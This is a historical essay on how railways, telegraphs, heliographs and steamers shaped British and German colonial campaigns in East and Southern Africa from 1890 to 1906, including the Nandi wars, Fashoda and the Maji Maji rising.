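The Nandi, a cattle-keeping people in the highlands north-east of the lake, had been fighting the British since before the railway began. British-led expeditions attacked them in 1895, when about a hundred young warriors died charging a column at the Kimondi river, and again in 1897. Their country lay beside the road to Uganda, and the government took little interest in them unless they threatened the road. One British officer called Kipture, the main post there, "merely a fort on the lines of communication". Local officials seldom reported Nandi raids on neighbouring peoples supposedly under British protection.

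In 1899 the railway committee's engineers moved the planned route south into the Nyando Valley. This brought the survey, a temporary telegraph line and caravans with parts for the lake steamer into areas that the government had left alone. New military posts followed at Molo, Fort Ternan and Port Ugowe, later renamed Kisumu. On 10 July raiders attacked 130 porters carrying steamer loads, killed two guards and took their rifles. The railway's parties had been using the valley for almost a year, and this was the first attack on them there. Officials could not agree whether the attackers were Nandi or Lumbwa, a closely related people now called Kipsigis, and they had too few troops to punish either.

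The telegraph was an easier target. On treeless stretches the builders had tied the wire with string to any available stick. Many Nandi wore wire as ornament, and a missionary doctor wrote in March 1900 that they had carried off several miles of it to sell, leaving Uganda without telegrams for ten days. In February raiders had also killed members of a telegraph party near Molo. The telegraph superintendent and the officer at Fort Ternan then argued over who should protect the repair gangs. Twenty-two telegraph workers arrived at the fort on 2 March without a rifle or a headman. Sir Harry Johnston, the government's special commissioner for Uganda, estimated that about 350 soldiers were already guarding the new route.

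A local informant changed his mind three times about who had killed the telegraph men before blaming the Kamelilo, a section of the Nandi. In late March about eighty soldiers, helped by other Nandi, surprised the Kamelilo at dawn after a night march. They killed fourteen people and took 185 cattle and 2,000 sheep and goats. Matson doubts that the raid achieved much. The soldiers left without bringing the warriors to battle or making their leaders agree to terms.

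The railway surveyors worked in the same valley until April 1900 and met no opposition. They lived in large camps with armed escorts, and the Nandi and Lumbwa often sold them food. The contrast suggests that the railway's presence alone did not provoke Nandi attacks. Small, poorly guarded groups with useful metal were worth robbing, while big camps were dangerous to attack and paid for their supplies. It is harder to know what the Nandi themselves thought. Matson talked with elders for more than a decade, but in his introduction to Matson's book, the historian John Lonsdale warns that readers will learn less from it about Nandi decisions than about British ones.

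The telegraph was of little use to the garrisons inside Nandi country. By 12 April 1900 Kampala was in contact with London whenever the line was intact, but at the end of that year the fort at Kipture still had no branch line. The Nandi could therefore cut the Uganda government's telegraph link, and the nearest fort had no connection to the line with which to call for help.

### The campaign of 1900

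Johnston expected troops to conquer the Nandi quickly whenever it suited the government, and planned to replace most of the regular soldiers in the region with police, including 100 constables for the Nandi district. Three months after the Kamelilo raid, the government was at war with nearly all of the Nandi. Charles Hobley, the official in charge of the district, later wrote that the British had been living "on the edge of a volcano".

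Colonel Evatt's despatch, published in The London Gazette in September 1901, describes a difficult start. On 9 July attackers killed nine of a 27-man patrol from Fort Ternan. Ten days later the Nandi wiped out an escort of 19 riflemen taking the mail to the coast. A warning to stop the mail had reached the officials too late. The escort was travelling at night, when rifles were least useful. For the first two months the troops mostly guarded convoys and explored country that the government knew almost nothing about.

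On 25 August some 300 Masai and Kamasia spearmen joined the expedition. Columns of about 40 riflemen and 100 Masai now went out for two or three days at a time with very little baggage. The spearmen moved faster than the soldiers and did much of the fighting. They also advanced behind their shields on caves where the Nandi could hide 200 or 300 cattle, while riflemen fired at the entrances. In October Evatt marched through the night to surprise the camp of Koitalel arap Samoei. Koitalel was the *orkoiyot*, the hereditary ritual leader whom the Nandi consulted about war, and the British called him a Laibon, or medicine man. The column took the camp, but Koitalel survived and led the Nandi for another five years.

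The railway played little part in this campaign. Even by March 1901 the railhead had only reached the Mau summit, a hundred miles from the lake. The expedition relied mainly on its Masai allies and on burning houses and grain, which left the Nandi short of food and shelter.

### 1905 and 1906: the war along the railway

Trains ran through the Nyando Valley from the end of 1901, but the attacks continued, and another expedition went out in 1903. Matson's account stops in early 1901 because a stroke in 1981 prevented him from writing the third volume, which would have continued to 1906. The fullest evidence for the last war is the official correspondence in The London Gazette (1906). It records in detail what the army did, but everyone who wrote it wanted the campaign to look like a success.

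On 26 September 1905 the commissioner of the East Africa Protectorate ordered an attack on the Nandi, who had refused to pay fines for raids on the railway and settlers or to hand over men accused of murder. Lieutenant-Colonel Harrison commanded twelve companies of the King's African Rifles, the British colonial army in East Africa, along with 200 police and 1,000 African levies, mostly spearmen.

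Harrison's plan depended on the trains. The Nandi were used to seeing soldiers stay at the stations, so he expected them to take alarm only when porters and spearmen gathered. He let them see one column assembling at Londiani, to the east, but brought in the porters and levies for the other three by train the night before they marched. At Nandi Fort officers then hid the spearmen in the soldiers' huts for a day. Two armoured trains, each carrying a company of soldiers and 50 levies, moved along the line and dropped men off at different places, so that the Nandi would think troops also filled the gaps between the columns.

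The main advance began on 21 October. The table shows the strengths given in the despatch and each column's losses up to the first days of November, as The London Gazette lists them.

| Force | Rifles | Machine guns | Levies | Killed | Wounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. I Column | 300 | 1 | 450 | 2 | 3 |
| No. II Column | 200 | 2 | 200 | 1 | 8 |
| No. III Column | 206 | 2 | 200 | 34 | 10 |
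| No. IV Column | 234 | 2 | 200 | 0 | 6 |
| Armoured trains | about 200 | – | 100 | 3 | 5 |

Thirty-one of the 40 dead belonged to one patrol that the Nandi ambushed near Kipturi on 26 October. Only three Masai spearmen escaped. Harrison put his total losses at 90 killed and wounded by 13 November, when he suspended operations. The lists for the separate columns account for only 75 of these, including three in November.

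Two days before the main advance, Captain Richard Meinertzhagen killed Koitalel, the chief Laibon, at a meeting that was supposed to discuss peace. Meinertzhagen claimed he acted to prevent an ambush. Harrison's report in The London Gazette mentions only Koitalel's "death" on 19 October, but puts it first among the reasons for the collapse of Nandi resistance, followed by the surprise of an attack from several directions at once and the speed of the columns, some of whose patrols covered 35 to 40 miles in a day. Harrison later recommended Meinertzhagen for his "keenness and hard work" as a company commander.

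By the end of October the force had taken 4,000 cattle and 8,000 goats and killed 250 Nandi, according to a press cable in the New Zealand Times' *Fighting in East Africa* (1905). Two weeks later Harrison thought his men had captured about three-quarters of the Nandi's livestock. The Nandi lived largely from their herds, so this loss harmed them much more than the deaths in battle. Poor intelligence led Harrison to believe that many of the remaining herds had gone to the Kapwaren district, but four columns searched it from 5 to 12 November and found few people and little stock.

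The London Gazette records that signallers linked Harrison's units by lamp and by heliograph, a mirror that flashes coded messages in sunlight. Many of the signallers were barely trained recruits. Mobile columns in the hills could not have used the telegraph along the railway, and signalling by light required no wire that had to be guarded.

### Moving the Nandi away from the line

The government now wanted land as well as submission. On 15 December the commissioner, James Hayes Sadler, met Nandi chiefs at Muhoroni, a station on the line, and gave the sections in the east of the country one month to move west into a reserve. The chiefs agreed, but few of their people went. Hayes Sadler wrote in The London Gazette that they had not believed the government was serious.

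On 19 January 1906 a line of companies 70 miles long began to drive the Nandi out. Three companies guarded the railway, and another waited at Molo to protect settlers and catch anyone who broke through. Officials had feared that the Lumbwa might join the Nandi, but the Lumbwa instead captured refugees and their cattle and handed them over. The force disbanded on 27 February.

Brigadier-General Manning, the inspector-general of the King's African Rifles, stated openly that the later operations were meant to clear the Nandi from territory next to the railway, because their attacks on labourers were interfering with track maintenance. Hayes Sadler claimed that the Nandi found the reserve as good as the country they had lost, but this is difficult to believe because they had refused to move until soldiers forced them.

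### How far the railway caused or ended the resistance

The railway made the Nandi wars larger but cannot have caused them by itself, since the Nandi had fought two British expeditions before the line came near them. The change of route brought posts, wire and labourers into the southern part of their country. European settlers then followed the line, and their cattle gave the Nandi another target for raids. The railway also gave the government a reason to take land. In 1900 a column could burn a district and leave, but once trains ran through the valley every day, officials wanted the people beside the track removed permanently.

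Nandi resistance continued for more than four years after the first locomotive reached Lake Victoria. The best evidence that the railway helped the army is the surprise of October 1905. Harrison suspended operations after 24 days, whereas Evatt's campaign had lasted from July to October. But Harrison also had more troops and better maps, and Koitalel was dead before the main advance began. Most of the fighting took place in hills that trains could not reach, and the fastest patrols went on foot.

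The railway let Harrison choose when and where to begin the campaign, a substantial advantage against a people whose sections had to gather their fighters and hide their herds. It could not keep the Nandi in the reserve after the columns left, so the government stationed a temporary garrison of 500 riflemen in their country, five times the number of police Johnston had planned for the district in 1900.

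## 1890 to 1914: telegraph lines and how governments used them

In 1899 a message from Berlin to Langenburg, a German station at the northern end of Lake Nyasa (now Lake Malawi), went by submarine cable to the East African coast and then by overhead wire down the coast to Kilwa, all within hours. African postal runners then carried it on foot through Songea to the lake, where a steamer picked it up. The journey from Kilwa to Langenburg took about a month.

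The table gives the mail times that Larson found for Langenburg.

| Route | In use from | To Langenburg | To the coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Dar es Salaam by sea, then up the Zambezi and Shire through Portuguese and British territory | 1894 | 50 days | 62 days |
| From Kilwa through Songea, with runners | 1898 | 33 days | 26 days |
| From Dar es Salaam through Mahenge, with runners | about 1900 | 30 days | – |

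A postal party usually consisted of an armed man in uniform and about five porters, and in some seasons it joined a trading caravan. Runners on the Kilwa route travelled faster to the coast than back because they carried parcels only on the inland journey. The time saved in 1898 came mostly from a shorter route on foot and had little to do with the telegraph. If an uprising had broken out near Langenburg that year, news of it would still have taken 26 days to reach the telegraph line.

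Runners carried many telegrams for the last part of the journey. In 1898–99 the Kilwa office sent 1,997 telegrams, received 1,891 and passed on another 1,527 to places further west. The coastal line did not run west from Kilwa, so the 1,527 must have gone by runner.

Heliographs could cover shorter gaps, if the sun was shining and nothing blocked the view. Ignoring haze, a signaller on a hill h metres above flat country can see a station on the plain up to about

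3.6 × √h kilometres

away. From a hill of 200 metres, this is about 51 km, or two and a half days' march. Cavalry at Omdurman used a heliograph to report from a ridge, and Kitchener's order to advance came back the same way.

### Building the German coastal line

The overhead telegraph line eventually ran 791 km along the coast of German East Africa, from Tanga in the north to Mikindani in the south. The imperial post office in Berlin treated it as part of Germany's own network and would not leave it to a private company. Post office engineers built the line in three stages.

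| Stage | Construction began | Line reached its end | Regular workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagamoyo to Tanga, 184 km | November 1891 | 8 October 1892 | about 80 |
| Dar es Salaam to Kilwa | August 1893 | 21 February 1894 | up to 92 |
| Kilwa to Mikindani | April 1897 | 24 September 1897 | about 90 |

Officials in Berlin chose hollow metal poles, made in Germany, before anyone had surveyed the route. They did not know what the climate and insects would do to wood, or whether the engineers could find suitable timber. Yet the Rufiji delta, halfway down the coast, had long exported mangrove poles for building, and dhows shipped at least 20,000 from Zanzibar's territory in 1859. On the last stage the engineers used some mangrove poles where salt might have corroded the metal.

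The line needed 12 poles per kilometre on straight stretches and 15 on curves, for a total of between 9,500 and 11,900. Two porters carried each pole to its place, which was manageable because dhows could land the poles at depots along the shore, a short distance from where they were needed. A line into the interior would not have had this advantage. The factory reels of wire were too heavy for dhows or porters, so workers at Tanga divided them into small coils, which meant the line crew had to solder many more joints.

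Workers were hard to find at first because two large caravans were about to leave Bagamoyo and porters from the interior preferred contracts that took them home. Soldiers moved the first 70 poles. The engineers also used 32 slaves from Pangani and borrowed ten craftsmen from a Catholic mission. Regular workers earned 12 rupees a month plus food. More than half of the African workers on the last stage cleared bush, while only eight strung the wire. Clearing was slow, and at one spot on the northern stage the crew needed three days to advance 480 metres. Bees and wasps living in hollow trees attacked the men who cut the trees down. South of Kilwa the main problem was drinking water. Women and children brought up to 40 loads of water a day, sometimes from four hours' walk away.

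Malaria repeatedly disabled the supervisors. According to an official report on the northern stage, more than half of the five Europeans were unable to work at any one time. Rudolf Krause, who led the work, later put the number at one at least and often two or three. Krause spent a week in hospital in February 1892, convalesced in Durban in June and returned to work in July, but doctors sent him back to Germany a month later. On the next stage, malaria disabled nearly a tenth of the African workers and contributed to two deaths among them.

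Rivers caused trouble for longer than the bush did. At Pangani the underwater cable from Germany was slightly too short, so the engineers built a platform on each bank to make up the difference. Laying the cable took three dhows, ten canoes and 200 labourers. Tides kept shifting the sandbanks, and the cable broke so often that in 1900 the engineers hung a wire across the river instead. The wire sagged so low at high tide that the government had to ban some boats from the channel. A 23-metre steel tower solved the problem in February 1906, more than thirteen years after the line opened.

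Because giraffes had run into the northern line, the engineers also ordered taller poles for the second stage and weakened the insulators, so that a giraffe would pull the wire off a pole without dragging down several others. In the far south, where they expected hippopotamuses, they strengthened the poles near grazing grounds.

### Who sent the messages

By 1914 the colony had 32 telegraph stations, about one for every 30,000 square kilometres. In 1912 they handled 315,970 telegrams, of which 97,000 were sent from the colony, 96,560 were received there and 122,410 passed through to other territories. People and offices in the colony therefore sent about 266 a day, or eight per station.

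Army officers, officials and European trading houses used the telegraph from the beginning. Larson does not separate official from private messages, so these totals cannot show how much of the traffic helped the government keep control. The transit traffic, nearly two-fifths of the total, probably had little to do with governing the colony.

Indian and Arab merchants preferred the telephone, which worked over the same coastal line, because many of them did not write in the Latin alphabet and they could bargain better in conversation than in a short telegram charged by the word. Non-Europeans in Dar es Salaam made 90 calls in January 1893 and 147 in April. A five-minute call cost one rupee, two and a half days' pay for a worker on the line. Merchants who could wait sent letters by dhow for about half the price of the German steamer post. Intercontinental cables were even more expensive, and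 their main customers were governments, news agencies and large firms.

Africans did much of the work of running the system. Some were telegraph operators at Kilwa by 1901, and soon only Africans patrolled the line.

### Rhodes's wire from the Cape to Cairo

In southern Africa, Cecil Rhodes's chartered British South Africa Company built the telegraph as it occupied the land. *Telegraph in Zimbabwe*, from the British telegraphy museum PK Porthcurno, traces the company's line north from Mafeking. The line reached Palapye, 390 km away, in October 1890, and Salisbury, now Harare, on 16 February 1892. The company used iron poles as far as the Lundi river and cheaper wooden ones beyond it, which were damaged by elephants, buffalo, grass fires and white ants.

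Rhodes's company had about 250 men, most of them supplied by the Tswana ruler Khama, and they built about five kilometres of line a day. The German crew north of Bagamoyo was a third the size and averaged little more than half a kilometre. However, the German average includes a long break for the rains, while the company's figure probably counts only working days.

Rhodes then became managing director of a separate firm, the African Transcontinental Telegraph Company, which was to carry the wire on towards Cairo. The line ran north-east from Salisbury to Tete, on the Zambezi in Portuguese territory. *Engineering Wonders of the World* dates the connection between Tete and the south to April 1898. By then the company had built a line to Tete from Zomba, in present-day Malawi. The telegraph continued to Abercorn, ten miles from the southern shore of Lake Tanganyika and close to the German frontier.

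*The Central African Telegraph*, an American newspaper report, describes how gangs built the line. Two white men and 200 Africans went ahead to survey the route and clear a path fifteen feet wide. A second gang widened it to sixty feet, because the stations were so far apart that repairing a break would be slow and expensive. Others followed to dig holes and plant iron posts from England.

North of Abercorn, the wire had to cross either German East Africa or the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium. Rhodes visited Leopold early in 1899 but doubted that the king would allow the line. *A Colonial Celebrity in the New Attention Economy* (2021), a study of Rhodes's publicity, quotes a note in which Kaiser Wilhelm II wrote that he would hang Rhodes if he could, but would make use of him instead. Rhodes and the Kaiser met in Berlin for forty minutes on 11 March and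 got on very well. Ten days later Bernhard von Bülow, the foreign secretary, told the German parliament that the government had reached an agreement with the telegraph company.

Rhodes had no official position, and Lord Salisbury had indicated that Rhodes should raise the subject of the telegraph and railway as a private person. Scott (2018), in *Transcontinentalism*, notes that Rhodes later pressed the British government to stop opposing a German cable to North America. Whatever his motives, he had good reason to help with the German cable, because his own telegraph line needed German permission.

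The telegraph was much easier to finance than the railway that Rhodes wanted to build along a similar route. He asked the British Treasury to support the railway, but according to Scott, the chancellor, Sir Michael Hicks-Beach, refused because the guarantee meant a liability of £60,000 a year for about 73 years. At £24 a mile, the average cost of the Sudan telegraph, 1,200 miles of wire would have cost less than £30,000. Forest and long-distance transport would have raised the price considerably, but even at five times the Sudan rate, the 1,200 miles would have cost less than three years of the railway guarantee.

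The Waimate Daily Advertiser's *Cape to Cairo Telegraph* (April 1901) reported that the line extended a hundred miles beyond the southern end of Lake Tanganyika. It put the total distance at 5,000 miles, with nearly 3,000 built from the Cape, 1,700 built from Egypt and over 1,200 still to be built. These parts add up to about 5,900 miles, so at least one figure is wrong. The line later reached Ujiji, 65 days' march from Dar es Salaam, so a message between the two towns could in principle have travelled faster by wire through Cape Town and the submarine cables than on foot across the colony.

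The telegraph line never crossed the gap between Ujiji and the Egyptian lines. *A Colonial Celebrity* cites the memoirs of a former German press chief, who blamed the failure on Ottoman objections to a line through Constantinople. Those objections could explain trouble with a connection to Europe, but they hardly explain why the builders stopped in the middle of Africa. The scheme lost its main promoter when Rhodes died in 1902. The commercial case was also modest, because submarine cables already connected Cape Town with England and the overland line would mainly have offered a lower price. The finished line would not have been secure for Britain either, since Germany could have closed it in wartime.

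The Waimate Daily Advertiser also claimed that the builders gave local people an electric shock or two, after which nobody would touch the line. Colonists told a similar story about the Ndebele, who they believed were terrified of the wire. PK Porthcurno reports that people elsewhere on the company's line regularly took wire to make bangles and snares, which gives reason to doubt these stories.

### Calling for troops, directing them and watching officials

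In December 1897, Kitchener telegraphed from Wadi Halfa to ask for a British brigade as reinforcements. A letter to Cairo would have had to travel nearly 780 miles by boat and train. The telegraph saved days, but the response still took weeks, and the first battalions did not arrive until January.

Bulawayo's telegraph line to Kimberley and Cape Town stayed open throughout the Ndebele and Shona risings of 1896–97, so the settlers could tell the Cape what they needed. PK Porthcurno considers the telegraph essential to the company's victory. But soldiers and supplies still had to reach the settlers by road, because the railway did not reach Bulawayo until October 1897.

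Governments could use the telegraph to direct columns in the field only if someone relayed the messages beyond the wire. In August 1905, during the Maji Maji rising, the German government stationed a telegraph technician at Samanga, on the coast north of Kilwa. Engineers connected the post to the main line, and a heliograph linked it to the Matumbi Hills inland. The technician could then pass orders from Dar es Salaam to troops in the hills and send back their reports. The technician also inspected the line every day.

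This arrangement needed soldiers to protect it. The government calculated that guarding the line south from Kilwa to Lindi would take six times as many troops as the northern section did. It preferred to use those troops for fighting, so it left the southern section out of service for ten months. It sent messages by steamer instead, which was slower but evidently good enough for ports on the coast.

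The telegraph also let the capital supervise its officials. The best evidence is the memoir of Methner, who joked that he welcomed breaks in his line at Moshi. He would have had no reason to welcome them if headquarters had used the telegraph only to send help. But the memoir did not appear until 1938, and one man's joke is not evidence of how many officials felt the same.

Officials without a telegraph had more freedom, but they got less warning of what was coming. In May 1895 the president of the German Colonial Society decided on a whim to take the coastal steamer to Lindi, which the telegraph line had not yet reached. He arrived unannounced and caught the local administration unprepared.

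### Fashoda: who could send a message in 1898

A government that controlled a telegraph line could also keep a rival government short of news. On 10 July 1898 Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand raised the French flag at Fashoda, on the White Nile about 400 miles south of Khartoum. His journey from Brazzaville, on the Congo, had taken sixteen months. Britain claimed the whole Nile valley for itself and Egypt, and the dispute brought Britain and France close to war.

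In *Fashoda*, Grenier (1976) explains that Marchand had few ways to communicate with Paris. His own route ran west, by steamer from Fashoda to his forward base at Mechra er-Rek, by runner to the Ubangi river, and by other steamers to Brazzaville. In September and October floating vegetation blocked the first steamer, so he could not reach his base. To the north, the British army controlled the river and the only telegraph, which ended at Khartoum. The French expeditions he expected from Ethiopia never arrived.

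The French government therefore knew very little. In mid-September, the Manawatu Herald's *Condensed Cablegrams* reported that the French Colonial Office denied receiving any news of Marchand, while Parisian newspapers were already celebrating his apparent success.

Kitchener learned of the French by accident. On 7 September a Mahdist steamer came down the river to Omdurman, not knowing that the city had fallen. Its crew said that black troops under white officers had fired on them at Fashoda, and British officers dug modern rifle bullets out of the hull. Kitchener left the next day with five steamers and met Marchand on 19 September.

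| News or message | Route | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Marchand's fight with the Mahdists on 25 August, to Kitchener | Mahdist steamer to Omdurman | 13 days |
| The meeting of 19 September, to London | Kitchener's steamer to Omdurman, then telegraph | About 6 days |
| French foreign minister's message of early October, to Marchand | Telegraph to Cairo and on to Khartoum, then British steamer | About 2 weeks |
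| Marchand's reports, to Paris | With Marchand to Cairo, then telegraph | Sent in late October, some of them months old |

Kitchener was back at Omdurman on 25 September, as The Spectator's *News of the Week* recorded, and London had news of his meeting with Marchand at Fashoda almost at once. Paris did not receive Marchand's account until about five weeks after the meeting. He had written 26 telegrams during the journey and at Fashoda, and they all went to Paris as a single report when he reached Cairo.

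The French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, needed British help to ask Marchand for a report. Salisbury agreed on 3 October to forward the request, but, according to The Spectator, he told his ambassador to add a reservation about what this favour implied. For a time the British doubted that the French had lost contact with Marchand and suspected a negotiating tactic.

British accounts of Marchand's position spread without an answer from him. A telegram from Cairo on 2 October, printed in Papers Past, quoted officers who said that hostile people had surrounded him, many of his men had deserted and the rest were delighted to be rescued. The German chargé d'affaires in London reported to Berlin that Marchand had run out of supplies and depended on the British. The British government published its despatches in mid-October, before the French government had heard Marchand's side.

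Marchand's reports described his position more favourably than Kitchener did. By 30 August he had received fresh supplies and had 90,000 cartridges. Grenier finds that Marchand's men were never short of food, because they could grow vegetables and buy from local people. But the danger Kitchener described had some basis. Marchand feared a Mahdist siege if the British failed to take Omdurman, and he told Paris that holding the area would require six companies of infantry and two batteries of artillery. He had one company and no artillery.

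A French telegraph to Fashoda would have corrected the exaggerations but not changed the balance of force. Kitchener had brought about 2,000 men, while Marchand had eight French officers and roughly a hundred Senegalese soldiers. The Lyttelton Times' *Britain and France* reported that the Admiralty was preparing an emergency squadron at Plymouth at the end of October. Grenier believes that Marchand's predicament had a real effect on the French decision to withdraw him. British control of communications probably made that predicament look worse and left Delcassé without evidence to argue otherwise, but France was already in a very weak position.

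The British government could not closely supervise events at Fashoda. In August Salisbury had told Kitchener to avoid recognizing French claims or fighting Ethiopian troops, but had left him to decide how to handle a meeting with the French. After Marchand set off for Cairo, his deputy, Captain Germain, sent patrols across the Nile despite an agreement to leave things as they were. The British commander, Lieutenant-Colonel Jackson, protested and then threatened to stop the patrols returning. Neither man could get an answer from his government in less than about two weeks. Marchand came back in time to restrain Germain, and the French left Fashoda on 11 December.

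## 1894 to 1907: revolts that cut the lines

The German coastal telegraph had been open as far south as Kilwa for about six months when rebels wrecked 20 km of it in September 1894. They uprooted poles, smashed insulators and cut the wire in many places. On 7 September several thousand men attacked the German fort in Kilwa.

Attacks like this test how far colonial control depended on the lines. If a government lost its telegraph or railway and then lost the surrounding country, the line was probably essential. If the government held on, it must have had another way to get news, food and troops. Revolts or disease broke lines of communication in German East Africa in 1894 and 1905, in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) in 1896 and in German South West Africa (now Namibia) in 1904. All of these governments survived, but some controlled very little for months.

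### Makunganya's revolt at Kilwa

Hassan bin Omari, known as Makunganya, was a Yao trader who controlled caravan routes between Lake Nyasa and the coast. German troops stormed his base in the Mavuji hills in June 1894, but he escaped. In September his men attacked Kilwa, but the garrison drove them off by about noon.

The damaged wire was Kilwa's only telegraph link with Dar es Salaam, the capital. The main counter-attack came more than a year later. Larson attributes the delay to a shortage of troops in the Schutztruppe, the German colonial army. In October 1894, according to ntz.info's *Lieutenant von Zelewski*, an expedition was storming Kalenga, the Hehe capital, far inland. The damage to the wire does not explain the delay, because ships could still carry news.

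The garrison survived the wait. *Geschosse*, a catalogue entry from Berlin's Ethnologisches Museum for eight bullets said to have been Makunganya's, states that the Germans controlled nothing outside their fortified headquarters. Makunganya's men raided a customs post down the coast and killed messengers. By the signs of consolidation used earlier, Germany did not control the Kilwa district during the fourteen months it had a garrison there.

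In the autumn of 1895 the governor assigned four companies under Lieutenant-Colonel Lothar von Trotha to the campaign. They burned whole villages and captured Makunganya within weeks, in November. The Germans executed him and fifteen others. A detachment then marched from Lindi to Dar es Salaam to warn local leaders that nobody was to touch the telegraph, a form of intimidation that was much cheaper than guarding the line.

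### The first week of the Maji Maji war

The next big attack on the telegraph came in July 1905, at the start of the Maji Maji war. The rising took its name from *maji*, the Swahili word for water, because many of the rebels trusted a water medicine to protect them from bullets. It spread across the south of the colony and had no single leader whom the Germans could capture. The government had 1,701 African soldiers and 659 African police for about a million square kilometres.

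The rising began in the Matumbi Hills, inland from Samanga, a coastal village about halfway along the telegraph line between Kilwa and the Rufiji river. The first reinforcements arrived quickly.

| Date in 1905 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July | The telegraph between Kilwa and Dar es Salaam fails |
| 1 August, morning | The line works again, and telegrams about the rising reach the governor |
| 1 August, 6 p.m. | A government steamer leaves Dar es Salaam with 70 African soldiers and a machine gun |
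| 2 August, soon after 2 p.m. | The steamer reaches the coast at Samanga |
| 2 August, before dark | The soldiers enter the village |

The troops therefore arrived about a day and a half after the telegrams. On 1 August about 1,500 men had attacked 38 police at Samanga for two hours, and that night the sergeant in command reported that he could hold out for at most two more days. The attackers had not returned by the time help came, so the police might have survived without it.

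The acting district officer at Kilwa also telephoned for the company at Lindi. Fifty-six of its soldiers arrived by steamer on 3 August. The next day the cruiser *Bussard* landed another 122 African soldiers at Kilwa.

Without the telegraph, news from Kilwa would have taken about a week to reach Dar es Salaam by a runner covering 40 km a day, or about a day by steamer if one had been in port. The telegraph therefore saved between one day and a week, but without ships the soldiers would still have had a long march.

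Two telegraph technicians reached Kilwa on 4 August. By then rebels had broken the northern line again. One technician followed it with a military escort and had it working by 7 August. Rebels kept damaging it almost every day until the army began to shoot everyone it caught interfering with the wire, and the line remained under threat for months. The repairs also took skilled workers from the other end of the colony. According to Larson, crews about to put up the steel tower at the Pangani crossing had to go south, and police and prisoners later supplied the missing labour to finish it.

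### Ten months without a wire to Lindi

The second technician went south from Kilwa and found worse damage. He repaired a stretch about as long as the one from Kilwa to Samanga. Guarding the whole line to Lindi would have taken six times the force used in the north, so the government then gave that section up. It was out of service from 27 August 1905 to 26 June 1906.

This decision roughly shows how much the government valued the telegraph. The northern section justified a permanent guard at Samanga because it linked the war zone with the capital and its reserves. The government did not think the southern section justified six times as many soldiers, because it joined two ports that already had a steamer.

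Repair crews returned in May and June 1906 and, as Larson reports, found damage that "exceeded all expectations". Fourteen sections were damaged, the longest of them 50 km. Rebels had uprooted 459 poles, enough for 31 to 38 km of line at the usual spacing of 12 to 15 poles per kilometre, so even the longest damaged section may have had some left standing. The crews soon found 359 of the poles. Others turned up later at various distances from the line, some after seasonal bush fires had burned off the vegetation.

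The army had already won much of the war, and the government had regained control of the southern coast, before the telegraph line to Lindi was working again. The government had removed the temporary telegraph link at Samanga on 29 January 1906, when the fighting nearby had eased.

### Liwale and Mahenge, beyond the wire

Neither the telegraph nor the steamers reached the interior. Two Germans and six African soldiers held the post at Liwale, about ten days' march from Kilwa. Rebels attacked it on 13 August 1905 and took it after two days.

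Three columns set out to relieve the post at Liwale. Rebels ambushed the first, from Songea, and killed its commander. The second, from Kilwa, heard that the post had fallen and fought its way back to the coast. The third, which had no contact with headquarters for over four weeks, left the Matumbi Hills on 20 August with 80 African soldiers and a machine gun, and reached Liwale on 9 September, more than three weeks too late.

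Liwale could hold out for only two days, and the relief force would have needed ten days to march there, so saving the post would have required a railway as well as a telegraph.

Nobody was close to providing one. In 1904 an engineer, Paul Fuchs, surveyed a possible railway from Kilwa to Lake Nyasa. He called talk of wagon traffic on the existing road "idle fantasy", in a passage that Larson quotes. Two contractors had tried and failed to open the southern routes to animal transport. But weeks before Fuchs set out, a party of missionaries had taken an abandoned oxcart from Liwale on towards the lake.

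The military station at Mahenge had a strong garrison and survived the slow communications that were fatal to the eight men at Liwale. It had no telegraph either, and a messenger from Dar es Salaam needed at least ten days to get there. Early in August the governor, Gustav Adolf von Götzen, sent a warning that the rising might spread to the district, with permission to recruit more soldiers. In October, according to WordDisk's *Uprising in the south and east of German East Africa, 1905–1907*, troops with machine guns marched from Mahenge to attack a camp of the Ngoni, who had joined the rising.

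### Burning the food

The Germans could bring in soldiers from outside the colony by sea. WordDisk describes the arrival of two cruisers with marines, reinforcements from as far away as New Guinea, and 1,000 regular soldiers from Germany in October 1905. Three columns then moved into the south, destroying villages, crops and food stores.

Sailors took part in the same kind of war. Hans Paasche, an officer from the *Bussard*, commanded a small detachment on the Rufiji. His memoir, *Im Morgenlicht*, describes burning huts, confiscated food and a panic among the porters.

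Burning food hurt both sides, but it hurt the people of the southern interior more than the army. At Liwale, rebels had burned or hidden the supplies, and the relief column could barely feed itself. But the army could bring in more food by sea, while the people of the interior had no outside supply to replace the harvest the army destroyed. The famine that followed killed far more people than the fighting did.

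Machine guns and rifles stopped the rebels from capturing the main stations, and hunger ended much of the resistance. The telegraph helped the government react in the first days, but it did not defeat the rising.

### Rhodesia in 1896: when the oxen died

In Rhodesia, rinderpest, a deadly cattle virus, damaged the line of communications more than the rebels did. When the Ndebele rose against the British South Africa Company in March 1896, the railway from the Cape ended near Mafeking, some 500 miles from Bulawayo, and ox-wagons carried nearly everything beyond it. According to *Best of Intentions?*, rinderpest had crossed the Zambezi that February. Van Onselen points out in *Reactions to rinderpest in southern Africa* that it had now reached a region with fairly well-developed communications. Road traffic probably helped to spread the disease, which then brought the wagons to a halt.

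The Heritage Portal's *Raid, Rhodes, Railways, Rinderpest, Rebellion and Ruin* says that the oxen died so quickly that drivers had to abandon fully loaded wagons. A press cable in Papers Past reported that only mules could be used, and that troops would take a month to reach Bulawayo from Mafeking and two months from Natal.

The settlers could still telegraph for help. Timewise Traveller says the Ndebele left the wire to Mafeking uncut, and according to the telegraph museum the line stayed open throughout. However, a cable in Papers Past reports a break 20 miles south of Bulawayo in the spring of 1896. The break was probably brief, and it came too late to stop the call for help, because a relief column was already on the road.

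Food was the bigger worry. According to Papers Past, officials told a meeting in Bulawayo on 16 April that 1,000 men were coming from Mafeking with enough provisions to feed 3,000 people for four months. At a kilogram per person per day, that is about 360 tonnes, which would have taken 12,000 porters or four or five trains to carry. Two days later the food supply was critical, and eighteen provision wagons were still up to 60 miles away. Chiefs in Bechuanaland, now Botswana, were helping the convoys get through.

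Relief columns arrived in May, but they could not end the war. The Ndebele withdrew to the Matopo Hills, south of Bulawayo, and in June the Poverty Bay Herald's *South African Affairs* reported that rinderpest almost prevented supplies from reaching the town. The same cable reported new outbreaks of revolt near Fort Salisbury, where the Shona were rising.

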